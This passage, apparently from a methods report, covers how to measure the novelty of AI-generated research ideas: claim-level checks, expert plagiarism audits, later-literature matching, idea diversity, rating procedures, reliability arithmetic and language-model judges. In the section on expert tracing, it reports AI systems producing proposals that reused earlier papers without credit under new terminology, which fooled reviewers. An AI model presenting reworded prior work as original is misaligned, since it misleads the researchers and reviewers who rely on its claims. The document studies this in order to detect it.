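These results are less impressive than they look because of how Wang and colleagues chose the test papers. The "novel" ones were recent papers from a leading conference and a leading journal, and the "non-novel" ones were the most cited older papers from the same venues. A famous older paper was usually very new when it appeared, and its area became crowded only after hundreds of other papers built on it. The test therefore shows that the measure can distinguish a crowded area from an empty one, but not that it can distinguish a new idea from a stale one published in the same month. An idea that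 solved a famous problem in a crowded field would probably score low.

### Checking one claim at a time

A single distance for a whole proposal does not distinguish its old parts from its new ones. ClaimNov, a tool Liu and colleagues built for their study of novelty checks, examines each contribution separately. It needs no human rater, but several of its steps rely on language models, so it shares the weaknesses of model judges.

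A small language model extracts the proposal's contributions, usually two or three, and labels each one as a problem, a method, a resource (such as a dataset) or a result. The same model has already done this for the abstract of every paper in the reference corpus.

For each claim, an embedding search finds the closest claims of the same type in earlier papers, taking at most one from each paper. It retrieves at least ten claims if the corpus has enough, and up to 40 in a large corpus.

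A language model grades how far each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) through 3 (partial coverage with important differences) to 5 (full coverage). Subtracting 1 from the grade and dividing by 4 gives a coverage value of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

For each claim, the program sorts the coverage values from highest to lowest and averages them, giving each value half the weight of the one before. It then takes a weighted average across claims, with a weight of 0.4 for a problem, 0.3 for a result, 0.2 for a method and 0.1 for a resource. Novelty is 1 minus this second average.

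Take a proposal with one problem claim and one method claim, and only three matches for each to keep the arithmetic short. The problem claim has coverage values of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the method claim has 0.25, 0.25 and 0:

problem coverage = (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.3125 / 1.75 = 0.75

method coverage = (1 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0) / 1.75 = 0.375 / 1.75 ≈ 0.21

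novelty = 1 − (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.21) / (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.43

The problem is largely old and the method is largely new, but the total leans towards "old" because problems count twice as much as methods. Liu and colleagues chose these weights for AI research and say that other fields would need different ones.

A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the list of claims with their closest matches and decides whether any single earlier paper already addresses substantially the same core problem with substantially the same approach. If one does, the model rejects the proposal and names the paper.

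The final step is necessary because the novelty score is a poor guide on its own. If one earlier paper fully covers every claim in a proposal and nine others are unrelated, the first match carries about half the total weight, so the proposal scores about 0.5 for novelty even though it is a complete copy. Liu and colleagues describe a real case in which a disguised copy scored 0.52 and a genuine conference paper scored 0.71. They also found that the score was barely better than chance at separating claims that reviewers had called new from claims they had called established, at about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. Plotting ClaimNov's average score over the years is therefore a poor way to track novelty. The share of proposals that it rejects, with the paper named for each, is easier to check.

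### How well novelty checks catch copies and spare new ideas

Liu and colleagues measured how many copies each check caught and how often it rejected ideas it should have passed, because a check that rejects everything would catch every copy. The copies were the 380 disguised proposals made from recent conference papers. Some only changed "we did" to "we propose", while others started from a different theory and left every method unnamed. For the second test, a model wrote 3,000 ideas based on NeurIPS 2025 papers. Another model picked out the ideas with at least one contribution that researchers published after March 2026 and no contribution that the model found in earlier literature. Liu and colleagues ran the checks on 400 of these ideas and counted each rejection as a false alarm.

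| Check | Copies caught (of 380) | Same proposals rejected with the original removed (of 380) | False alarms on ideas published later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| The AI Scientist's check | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent's check | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov without its claim list | 373 | 57 | 11.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

ClaimNov caught 97 percent of the copies and named the right paper for all but one of those it caught. The check from CoI-Agent, another research agent, did nearly as well, and the difference is not reliable after accounting for the many proposals that share the same source. The version without a claim list, in which the final judge reads the eight closest abstracts instead, gave many more false alarms.

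Two further results suggest that ClaimNov has a low false-alarm rate partly because it is lenient. Human annotators checked 45 of the ideas that researchers had supposedly published only later, and found 17 of them in earlier papers. ClaimNov had passed all 17. The researchers also collected 407 generated ideas that had not been deliberately disguised and that a language model had matched to an existing paper. ClaimNov rejected 18 percent of them, while the version without the claim list rejected 55 percent. Those matches are noisy, since annotators confirmed only 9 of the 15 they checked, but a variant of ClaimNov rejected just one of the nine. ClaimNov is good at finding reworded copies but seems much weaker at finding the looser repetition that models produce on their own.

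The size of the corpus also matters. In the main test, the check had to find the original among no more than 20 papers, while a real search covers millions. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the corpus to about 200 papers for 40 of the originals, the check caught 28 of the hardest disguises, down from 35.

### Proposals that experts traced to earlier papers

Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 researchers in language processing to presume that 50 AI-generated documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. The documents were ten papers by The AI Scientist, four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and 36 new proposals made with Si and colleagues' software. The experts rated each document for overlap with earlier work. A 5 meant that the method corresponded step by step to one or two existing papers, and a 4 meant that much of it combined methods from two or three papers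 without credit.

The researchers then emailed the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the ratings according to their replies. Seven documents kept a 5 and five kept a 4, so the source authors confirmed substantial reuse in 24 percent of the 50 documents. The figure rises to 36 percent if it includes cases in which the researchers could not reach any author. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

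One of the confirmed cases was a published example from Si and colleagues' study, a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". It matched a 2023 paper on measuring how confident a language model is in its answers. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" appears in the proposal as a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the original study had not noticed the match, probably because they were rating the proposals rather than searching for sources. Specialists reviewing blind can therefore wrongly rate a proposal as highly novel.

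The experts' instructions may have raised the 24 percent figure. People told to find plagiarism may see it in ordinary similarity, and in four cases the source authors lowered the rating by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi also gave the experts no human proposals to check, so nobody knows how many of those they would have flagged. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources. The figure is good evidence that reuse was common in these systems in 2024, but it does not measure how much more often they reuse work than people do.

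Automated tools often failed on the same task. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write 480 deliberately plagiarised proposals, each from one known paper. When a model received both the proposal and the original, it recognised the copy about 89 percent of the time. But when it had to find the original through a literature search, the success rate fell to 51 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69 percent for GPT-4o. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, detected none of the 36 proposals they were tested on.

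This also helps explain why Si and colleagues' filter gave such different results in the two studies. It discarded only about 1 percent of the proposals in the original software, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a live search, but rejected nearly everything in Liu and colleagues' test, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small fixed collection of papers. If the team with models A and B upgraded the model inside its novelty check between rounds, that alone could greatly change the share of rejected proposals.

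To compare the two models, the team could draw the same number of proposals at random from each, hide which model wrote them, and give specialists a fixed time to search for each proposal's source. This would give the share of each model's proposals that were traced to a source, with a list of papers that anyone could check. If that share stayed the same while the panel's novelty scores rose from 5.0 to 5.9 (both invented figures), the higher scores would not mean that model B repeats published work less often.

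### Matching ideas with papers published later

Later literature offers another kind of evidence. If a system with access only to papers from before June 2023 proposes something that researchers publish in 2024, the proposal was at least realistic enough for someone to pursue. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, turned this into a score. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote 200 ideas on ten topics in AI, half of them with the help of a literature search limited to papers from before June 2023. An embedding search then compared each idea with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025 and kept up to 20 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Each matched paper has an impact value:

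impact = 0.6 × citations, scaled from 0 to 1 + 0.4 if the paper appeared at a leading conference

An idea's score is the highest impact among its matches, or 0 if it has none.

Of the ideas written with a literature search, 81 percent matched a later paper, compared with 42 percent of those written without one. The average HindSight scores were 0.297 with a search and 0.119 without. A model judge rated the two sets almost equally overall but rated the ideas written without a search as more novel. Among the ideas written with a search, those the judge rated more novel tended to score slightly lower on HindSight (a correlation of −0.29).

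Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound new. The data also fit a simpler explanation, which is that HindSight does not compare ideas with papers published before June 2023. An idea that repeats a popular method from 2022 may score well because it will resemble many later papers on the same subject, while a really unusual idea will resemble few of them. One would therefore expect HindSight scores to correlate negatively with novelty even if the judge were perfectly accurate.

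A match is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the embeddings mainly capture topic. Nearly all of these texts have similarities between 0.91 and 0.98, so with the threshold at 0.93, almost every idea matches something. The score also depends heavily on the conference bonus. A few papers have far more citations than the rest, so scaling citations from 0 to 1 puts most papers close to 0. A conference paper with few citations therefore scores just over 0.4, and the median score of the ideas written with a search was 0.403. For many ideas, the score probably reflects little more than whether one of up to 20 related papers appeared at a well-known conference.

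Llama 3.3's training data runs to December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so it may include some of the papers that the model's output seemed to anticipate.

An idea without a match scores 0 but may still be good. Perhaps nobody had the money or equipment to try it within the 30 months, or someone published it in a field outside the ten topics. Some unmatched ideas may be sleeping beauties that the field has yet to recognise. Others are too vague to match anything, like one proposal for a "game-theoretic framework" that the model judge rated 8 out of 10.

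The check is more useful after a search of the earlier literature. If specialists find no source before the as-of date, and a paper published afterwards has the same problem and method, the system probably reached a new idea before the field did. Someone has to read both texts to confirm the match. The models also need equally long windows after their own as-of dates, since a model with three years of later papers has a better chance of a match than one with a single year. The method is slow. With a 30-month window, the results for ideas that model B produces in October 2026 would not be complete until April 2029.

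### The range of a model's ideas

All the measures so far judge ideas one at a time, so a model could score well on every one of them by rewording the same good idea many times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models A and B each write 100 proposals. A's proposals have an average novelty of 5.0 and 60 of them are distinct, while B's average 5.9 but only 15 are distinct. A laboratory looking for one promising project may still prefer B, but a field that relied on B would explore fewer directions. The average novelty doesn't show this difference, so the team also needs to report how varied the proposals are.

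The usual measure of range is the average distance between all pairs of ideas on the same topic:

range = the average of 1 − cos(idea *i*, idea *j*) over all pairs *i*, *j*

The average distance between a model's ideas can also mislead. If a model writes 50 copies of one idea and 50 copies of another, and the distance between the two ideas is 1, the average over all 4,950 pairs is about 0.5. A hundred different ideas, each at a distance of 0.5 from all the others, have almost the same average. Evaluators should therefore also count distinct ideas, using the same similarity threshold for every model, because a stricter or looser threshold would change the count. Si and colleagues' software, for example, treats two ideas as duplicates if their similarity is above 0.8.

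Gupta and Pruthi found that AI proposals covered a narrower range than human papers, even after the software had removed such duplicates. They compared the titles of up to 100 AI proposals with those of 100 human papers on each of twelve topics. The AI titles were spread only 0.76 times as widely around their centre, and a very simple program that used word counts could tell AI titles from human ones 94 percent of the time. Titles give only a rough idea of what a project involves, so this result was preliminary.

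*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) studied the question on a much larger scale. The counts vary between versions of the paper, and the July 2026 version covers 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. Tang and Yang combined five scaffolds with five language models. In each run, they provided five related papers as a starting point and asked for something novel. Four of the scaffolds could also search for more literature.

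Within the same research area, the average distance between AI ideas was 0.554, compared with 0.599 between human papers. The gap of 7.5 percent is modest, but it appeared with every scaffold and every model, and in 11 of the 12 scientific fields (mathematics was the exception). Using several systems together didn't close the gap, since ideas from different language models were still only 0.570 apart on average.

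The AI ideas also stayed near the papers they started from. Their average distance from the centre of the five starting papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. Part of this gap may come from the choice of human papers, because authors often cite a paper for a dataset or a passing remark and then write about something else, whereas the agents had to build on all five. The scaffold made a large difference to the AI ideas' distance, which averaged 0.265 for a single request without a search tool and 0.382 for a scaffold in which several agents discuss the proposal.

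Tang and Yang then had a language model separate each idea into a research question and one or more methods. About 90 percent of the ideas included a method that did not appear in the five starting papers, but only 10.5 percent included a new question. With only five papers for comparison, many of the methods counted as new were probably well known elsewhere. The low figure for questions is more informative, because the agents rarely changed the problem even though a question only had to be absent from those five papers to count as new.

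The study provides little evidence on whether newer models have a wider range. Four of its five models were fairly small open ones, and the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range, at 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers. The five came from different developers and were not successive versions of one system, so the result does not establish a decline. To measure a trend, the team would have to give each model the same starting papers, scaffold and number of attempts. The number of attempts matters most for measures that pool a model's ideas. Tang and Yang, for instance, measured what share of the following year's most common keywords appeared anywhere in the ideas (28.5 percent for AI ideas and 36.5 percent for human papers). A model that writes more proposals will cover more of those keywords.

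## Collecting expert ratings

A specialist can tell an original proposal from a confused one, which the distance measures cannot do. But specialists also miss things. For example, reviewers rated a reworded 2023 paper as a new idea. The team with models A and B can prevent some of these mistakes through how it collects ratings, and two surveys give evidence on how to do this. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of scientists to rate AI-generated ideas based on the scientists' own papers. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) asked 110 leaders of research groups how interesting they found ideas that a model had written for them personally.

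### A rating procedure

The team should recruit raters separately for each topic, from people who have recently published on it. A plant geneticist may know little about how lettuce keeps after harvest and could easily mistake an old result for a new one. Bao and colleagues asked each scientist how well they remembered the paper behind the ideas, on a scale from 1 to 5, and used only the ratings of those who answered 3 or higher. The team can ask raters how well they know the topic in the same way. Bao and colleagues also gave the scientists a short test before the rating began. One item asked whether it was more likely that regular exercise reduces the risk of heart disease or that drinking two litres of soda a day improves memory. Questions like this catch people who aren't reading, but they can't show who is a good judge of novelty.

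Raters should not know whether a person, model A or model B wrote a proposal. Bao and colleagues told their scientists that the ideas came from AI, and some of those they contacted sent hostile replies while others offered to collaborate. Such attitudes affect all ideas about equally if every idea comes from AI, but they would distort a comparison with human ideas. Style can also reveal the source, so all proposals need the same template and length limit. If the team uses a language model to even out the style, that model should be neither A nor B, since either might improve a proposal while rewriting it. Someone should then check that the content is unchanged.

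A bare scale from 1 to 10 leaves each rater to decide what a 6 means. Bao and colleagues described three of the nine points on their scale. A 1 was a rephrasing of the background that the rater had just read, a 5 added some new ideas of an expected kind, and a 9 followed an unconventional line of reasoning and could have important implications if it proved true. The last description mixes novelty with importance. All three also compare the idea with a short summary instead of the literature, so an idea that someone published decades ago could earn a 9 if the summary did not mention it. For the 1-to-10 scale in the invented case, the team could use descriptions like these:

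| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | One earlier paper has the same problem and essentially the same method |
| 3–4 | Earlier papers have the problem and the method together, and the proposal changes the setting or a detail |
| 5–6 | The problem and the method are both known, but no earlier paper joins them |
| 7–8 | The method, or the way of posing the problem, has no close precedent |
| 9–10 | The proposal opens a problem nobody had posed, or drops an assumption that the field shares |

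The lower score in each pair is for ideas that only just fit the description.

Raters cannot apply these descriptions without looking for earlier papers. Before asking for a score, the form should ask the rater to search for a fixed time, say fifteen minutes, cite the closest work they find from before the as-of date, and write a sentence on how the proposal differs. A rater who has just cited an article on evening watering is unlikely to give the dusk-watering proposal an 8, and anyone can check the citation later. Once all the raters of a proposal have scored it, the team can show them one another's citations and let them revise their scores. It should keep both the original and revised scores, because the revised ones are better informed but no longer independent.

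Feasibility and importance need their own questions. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, concludes that results about ideas are easiest to interpret when novelty, feasibility and the usefulness of feedback are measured separately. The ideas should appear in random order, as in Bao and colleagues' survey, because raters' scores can fall as they go on. Gu and Krenn found that average interest fell by about 0.0038 points with each further idea, or 0.18 points over a questionnaire of 48. If 24 ideas from model A always came before 24 from model B, a decline of that size would lower B's average score by about 0.09 points relative to A's on a 5-point scale.

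The panel should also rate human-written proposals on the same topics, to show whether the hypothetical average of 5.9 is above or below the average for ordinary human proposals. The people who write them need a realistic amount of time. In Gu and Krenn's study, PhD students had ten minutes per idea and no internet access, while the experts in Si and colleagues' study had ten days and were paid. A model that outscores the students may still score below the experts. Adding a few reworded copies of published papers without telling the panel would show how often it recognises old work.

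### Ideas based on the raters' own papers

Bao and colleagues began with 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review. All appeared after 2023, with 68 percent in biology, 20 percent in medicine, 9 percent in social science and 3 percent in chemistry. OpenAI's model o3-mini summarised each paper's background and central puzzle, and separately listed the authors' hypotheses. In one example, some lenders make a group of borrowers jointly responsible for one another's loans, and the puzzle is why these borrowers repay more often than similar people who borrow alone. The authors' hypothesis is that group members watch and put pressure on each other. The researchers discarded summaries that revealed the hypothesis and gave the rest to 26 language models, which had to propose their own hypotheses.

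Nineteen of the 26 systems were ordinary chat models. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and two were agents that search the web. The newest systems are from 2025, so the results do not cover today's leading ones.

Each author received five of the ideas about their paper, chosen to be as different from one another as possible, with at least two from chat models and at least two from reasoning models or agents. The author rated each idea from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and the probability that it was true, and then said how likely they would be to study it for a new paper. The researchers invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 took part. Of these, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings that the researchers kept.

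Only 6 percent of the people invited took part. They closely resembled the rest in career length, publications, citations, earlier use of AI and choice of subtopic, and weighting the data to correct for small differences barely changed the results. But nobody knows what the people who didn't take part thought of AI, and scientists who consider AI ideas worthless may be less willing to spend fifteen minutes rating them. The average scores are therefore less trustworthy than comparisons between ideas that the same person rated, and most of the findings below depend on those comparisons.

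### What made scientists want to pursue an idea

Novelty had only a small effect on scientists' willingness to study an idea. When a scientist rated one idea a point more likely to be true than another, they were on average 0.31 points more willing to study it, with the other ratings held equal. An extra point of feasibility added 0.13, and an extra point of novelty added 0.12. Scientists would therefore be slightly more willing to study an idea that was two points less novel but one point more probable. If the team asked its panel only which ideas were worth pursuing, model B could get higher ratings by proposing safer ones. Scientists gave probability somewhat more weight in biology and medicine (about 0.33) than in social science (0.27). Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because failed experiments cost more in biology and medicine.

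The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance as the cosine similarity between each AI idea and the scientist's published hypotheses. An increase of 0.1 in similarity went with a novelty rating about 0.3 points lower, but with higher ratings for feasibility (0.23) and probability (0.34). Between ideas with equal ratings, the same increase still went with a 0.13 rise in willingness. The researchers call similarity the strongest single driver of willingness, but that depends on the units. An increase of 0.1 in similarity went with about the same rise in willingness as one extra point of novelty.

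Lower novelty ratings for familiar ideas are partly correct, because an idea that matches the author's preprint is no longer new. The authors' greater willingness to pursue these ideas is harder to defend. It could be favouritism, or they may have known that the ideas suited their equipment and skills, which no rating measured.

Seniority affected scientists' willingness to pursue AI ideas but had no clear effect on their ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability. The most cited scientists in a field were 0.16 points less willing than the least cited. Social scientists account for most of this difference. When the researchers estimated each field separately, the difference was 0.51 points in social science and between 0.06 and 0.12 in the other three fields, where it is probably too small to distinguish from no effect. A panel with more senior members than last year's might therefore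 be less willing to pursue AI ideas but still rate their novelty the same way.

Social scientists rated AI ideas lower than other scientists did on all three measures of quality. Bao and colleagues attribute this to language models doing worst in fields with competing interpretations and no consensus to imitate. Social scientists could also just be stricter. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because respondents rated only AI ideas from their own field. Strictness would be the better explanation if social scientists had also rated human hypotheses and marked them down just as much.

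### Narrow ideas and missing null hypotheses

Further findings come from analysing the text of the ideas, without ratings. The chat models proposed very similar hypotheses for the same paper, even when they came from different companies. Reasoning models differed more from the chat models, from people and from one another. Bao and colleagues found no reliable difference between reasoning models and people in the range of their ideas. The reasoning models are mostly newer, so their difference from the chat models may be a real change between model generations, but it concerns the variety of the ideas, not the novelty of each one.

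All the models, including the agents with web search, also proposed null hypotheses less often than people did, though people seldom proposed them either. A null hypothesis claims that there is no effect, difference or relationship, for example that joint responsibility has no influence on repayment. Such a claim can be very original if everyone in the field assumes the opposite. The researchers trained a program to recognise these statements. They attribute the models' lower rate to training text that contains few null results, because journals seldom publish them.

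The instructions may also partly explain why the models left out null results. They called for hypotheses that were "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible", and the models may have learned that null results are rarely published. The title's claim that AI "lacks the imagination" to negate is therefore stronger than the evidence. An easy test would be to repeat the experiment without the word "publishable".

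The finding is a reason for the team to record what kind of claim each proposal makes. Raters judge the ideas in front of them, so if none is a null hypothesis, nothing prompts the panel to notice that null hypotheses are missing.

### The case for and against authors as raters

Authors know their puzzle better than almost anyone. They have read the closest papers and may remember failed attempts that nobody published. They also have a reason to read carefully, because a good idea could become their next project. By asking authors, Bao and colleagues found qualified raters for thousands of narrow subjects. Recruiting a separate panel for each subject would be very hard.

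The disadvantage is that authors are judging alternatives to their own hypotheses. Some will dislike a rival explanation, and others will prefer whatever fits their current work. Usually only one person rated each idea, so the survey results can't show whether an unusual rating was due to the idea or the rater. Selecting five very different ideas may also have made the chat models look better than they are, because their typical ideas resembled one another and so were less likely to reach an author.

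Authors could still be useful for comparing models A and B. Both models would work from the same papers, and each author would rate ideas from both without knowing which model produced them, so that strict and lenient authors would affect the two averages equally. The papers would have to be unpublished, or at least newer than the training text of both models. Otherwise model B might have learned an author's hypothesis in training and repeated it. Judging by the survey, the author would then rate B's idea as less novel but be more eager to pursue it. A second specialist who did not write the paper should rate the same ideas, as a check on the author's preferences.

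### Interest is a different question

Gu and Krenn asked 110 research group leaders to rate how interesting they found each idea on a scale from 1 to 5, but not to rate its novelty or their willingness to pursue it. The leaders all worked at Germany's Max Planck Society, 104 of them in natural-science institutes. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had written each idea as a joint project between the rater and another Max Planck researcher, using the titles of both people's recent papers. The leaders submitted 4,451 ratings, averaging 2.40. The most common rating was 1, given to 37 percent of the ideas, while 25 percent received a 4 or 5.

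Gu and Krenn treat interest as an early sign that an idea deserves more thought. Interest overlaps with novelty, since psychologists have found that people tend to be interested in new and complex things they can make sense of. But a new idea can be too obscure to engage anyone, and researchers can be fascinated by an idea about a familiar question in their own work. Interest also depends on the reader. The leaders who rated the ideas were less interested when the proposed partner's field was further from their own, either because distant combinations work less well or because the leaders cared less about ideas far from their own work. The data cannot separate these explanations because each rater was also a partner in the proposed project.

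An increase in novelty could therefore leave a measure of interest unchanged, or even lower it. If model B proposed bolder links between distant fields than model A, its ideas might be more novel but interest the raters less. Predicted citations are no substitute either. For two-thirds of the ideas, GPT-4 had to combine a given pair of concepts. The leaders rated these ideas slightly lower when a program had chosen the pair for its high predicted citations than when the pair was random (2.35 against 2.45), although chance could explain the difference.

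The study also compares model generations on a small scale. Six of the leaders, who did not know the sources, rated 148 ideas by PhD students and 160 by GPT-5.2, a much later model than GPT-4. The students' ideas averaged 2.47 and GPT-5.2's averaged 2.58. The same six leaders had earlier given GPT-4's ideas an average of 2.50, but their standards may have changed since then. GPT-5.2's lead of 0.08 over GPT-4 could also easily be due to chance, and reliably detecting a difference that small would take more than 4,000 ratings of each model.

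Direct comparisons gave clearer results with fewer ideas. Three leaders compared 180 pairs of ideas, each with one from GPT-4 and one from its successor, GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-4o's idea in 61 percent of pairs and GPT-4's in 31 percent. In another test, a single leader preferred the idea from o1, an early reasoning model, to GPT-4o's in all 11 pairs. These tests had too few raters to establish a trend, and the second reflects only one person's taste. Still, raters choosing between two ideas don't have to decide what a 3 means, and the team could easily add such a question about novelty to its form.

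### How far raters agree

Because only one author rated each idea, Bao and colleagues measured agreement using other data, the reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences between 2017 and 2025. They took pairs of papers from the same conference and ordered each pair by the score from one reviewer of each paper. They then checked whether the scores from a second reviewer of each paper gave the same order. The orders matched 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

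This figure probably understates how well people agree, because the scores it compares for two papers usually come from different people. A strict reviewer can give the better paper a lower score than a lenient reviewer gives the worse one. Two people who had each read both papers would probably agree more often.

Reliability expresses agreement in a form that is easier to use in calculations. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the ideas, with the rest coming from differences between raters and from chance. A reliability of 0 means that the ratings are pure noise, and 1 means that all raters give an idea the same score. If scores follow a normal distribution, reliability *r* and pairwise agreement are related as follows, with the arcsine in radians:

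share of pairs in the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

An agreement of 61 percent corresponds to a reliability of about 0.34. Those reviewers gave overall scores to finished papers, many in computer science, so the reliability of novelty ratings for proposals could well differ. For planning, 0.3 is a reasonable guess until the team runs a pilot.

Averaging several ratings of the same idea cancels out some of the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* ratings:

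reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.3, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.56. Reaching 0.8 takes about ten ratings, since nine give 0.79. By the first formula, two separate panels of three would put a pair of ideas in the same order 69 percent of the time, and two panels of ten would do so 80 percent of the time.

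Three ratings are therefore too few to identify the best idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's ideas average 5 and three raters give one of them an average of 8. Part of that high score is probably luck, so the best estimate of the idea's average from a very large panel is 5 + 0.56 × (8 − 5), or about 6.7.

High reliability is also no proof that the raters are right, since they may all have missed the same earlier paper.

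### How many ratings the comparison needs

Comparing the averages of two models is easier than ranking single ideas, because the noise also cancels out across ideas. Suppose that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 (another invented figure) and a reliability of 0.3. The variance is then 1.8² = 3.24, of which 0.97 comes from differences between ideas and 2.27 from raters and chance. Three ratings per idea reduce only the second part:

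variance of an idea's average score = 0.97 + 2.27 / 3 = 1.73

The team needs 15.7 × 1.73 / *d*² ideas from each model to detect a true gap *d*, by the same rule as for executed studies (an 80 percent chance of detection with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level). Detecting the invented gap of 0.9 takes 34 ideas, or about 100 ratings, per model. Detecting a gap of 0.3, a third as large, takes nine times as many, about 300 ideas and 900 ratings per model.

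The team needs fewer ideas if it gives both models the same topics. Some topics lead to more novel proposals than others, and comparing A's and B's ideas topic by topic removes those differences. If the average scores of two ideas on the same topic have a correlation of *c*, the number of ideas needed is multiplied by 1 − *c*. Having the same three people rate both ideas on a topic reduces the number further, because a strict rater lowers both scores. The table uses an invented correlation of 0.3. Its last row also assumes that half of the variance from raters and chance comes from how strict or lenient each rater is.

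| Design | Gap of 0.9: ideas per model | Ratings per model | Gap of 0.3: ideas per model | Ratings per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating per idea | 63 | 63 | 566 | 566 |
| Three ratings per idea | 34 | 102 | 302 | 906 |
| Three ratings, same topics | 24 | 72 | 211 | 633 |
| Three ratings, same topics and raters | 17 | 51 | 146 | 438 |

(All figures follow from the invented assumptions. The smallest samples need one or two more ideas than the formula gives.)

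With a fixed number of ratings, rating many ideas once is more efficient than rating a few ideas three times, as the first row shows. The team should still collect three ratings per idea for at least part of the sample, because one rating per idea gives no measure of agreement, and three people searching for earlier work will find more of it than one. At the $25 per review that Si and colleagues paid, the ratings in the second row would cost about $5,100 for both models with a gap of 0.9 and about $45,300 with a gap of 0.3. The fifteen-minute search would probably raise the fee.

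These calculations assume that the ideas are a random sample of each model's output, that ratings vary equally for both models, and that the team tests one difference it chose in advance. They also assume that no rater has much influence on only one model's average. If one strict person rates twenty of A's ideas and none of B's, B gains an advantage that the formula doesn't account for, so each rater should receive the same number of ideas from both models. The invented averages of 5.0 and 5.9 violate this last assumption because a different panel rated each model. Collecting more ratings from the same two panels would not help, because any difference in their strictness would still affect the gap between the averages.

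## Using language models as judges of novelty

Having one panel rate both models' ideas avoids differences in standards between panels, but the team would have to recruit and pay a panel again for every new model. A model judge, a language model that rates or compares research for novelty, is far cheaper. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) paid $4.91 to have Claude Opus 4.6 judge 308 ideas once each, or about 1.6 cents per idea, whereas Si and colleagues paid $25 per expert review.

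At that price, a team can rate every idea its models produce instead of a sample. It can also store the ideas and have the same judge, or a better one, rate them all again years later, which a human panel could not realistically do. However, recent tests of model judges have found large errors in both directions, so their scores are not safe to use without checking them against expert ratings.

### Single ratings, pairwise choices and retrieved papers

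In the simplest method, the model reads one idea and a definition of novelty, then returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer scores finished papers in much the same way. A model can rate the same idea differently each time, so evaluators often ask several times and take the average score or the majority verdict. Rating ideas one at a time suits comparisons across many model generations because every idea gets a score on the same scale, whatever year it comes from.

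In a pairwise set-up, the judge reads two ideas and picks the more novel one. Judges sometimes favour an idea because of its position, so evaluators show each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the judge's picks differ. If model B's ideas won 60 of 100 pairs, for example, this win rate would show that the judge usually found them more novel, but not by how much.

In either set-up, a program can retrieve related papers from before the as-of date, and the judge then reads their abstracts along with the idea. ClaimNov is an elaborate version of this. Without retrieval, the reference corpus is whatever the judge retained from its training, and nobody can list its contents or give its exact cutoff date.

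### How much the wording of the request matters

To test judges, Sternlicht and colleagues took ideas of known novelty from ICLR 2026, a conference that publishes its reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the passages in which reviewers called a contribution new or not new. A PhD student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47. An idea counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference had accepted the paper with ratings in the top tenth of its area. An idea counted as less novel if it met the opposite conditions. This gave 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones. The judges read only the abstracts, without the experimental results.

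These are clear cases, so the test should be easier than real use. The novel papers also had much higher overall ratings, which means a judge could do well by recognising good papers rather than new ideas.

For a second test, Sternlicht and colleagues replaced the less novel human ideas with 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model received only the name of a research area and had one attempt, with no search tool. Nobody rated all of these ideas. The researchers assumed that each was less novel than any of the 154 novel human ideas and call this a weak label.

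To check the assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas came from a model. The researchers chose 25 of the pairs because Opus 4.6, their strongest pairwise judge, had disagreed with the labels there, so the assumption was most likely to fail on those pairs. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the machine-written ideas novel. One person's view of 30 pairs cannot confirm every label, but it suggests that Opus 4.6 was wrong in most of the 25 disagreements.

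The six judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. The researchers varied the wording of the request, retrieval, the amount of reasoning, the format of the ideas and the number of repeated verdicts, one at a time. Wording had the largest effect. The table gives the percentage of correct choices between a human idea and a machine-written one, with ties counted as half correct.

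| Judge | Detailed definition of novelty | Told that reviewers found one idea novel and the other not | Asked only which idea is novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1 | 95.5 | 77.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 |
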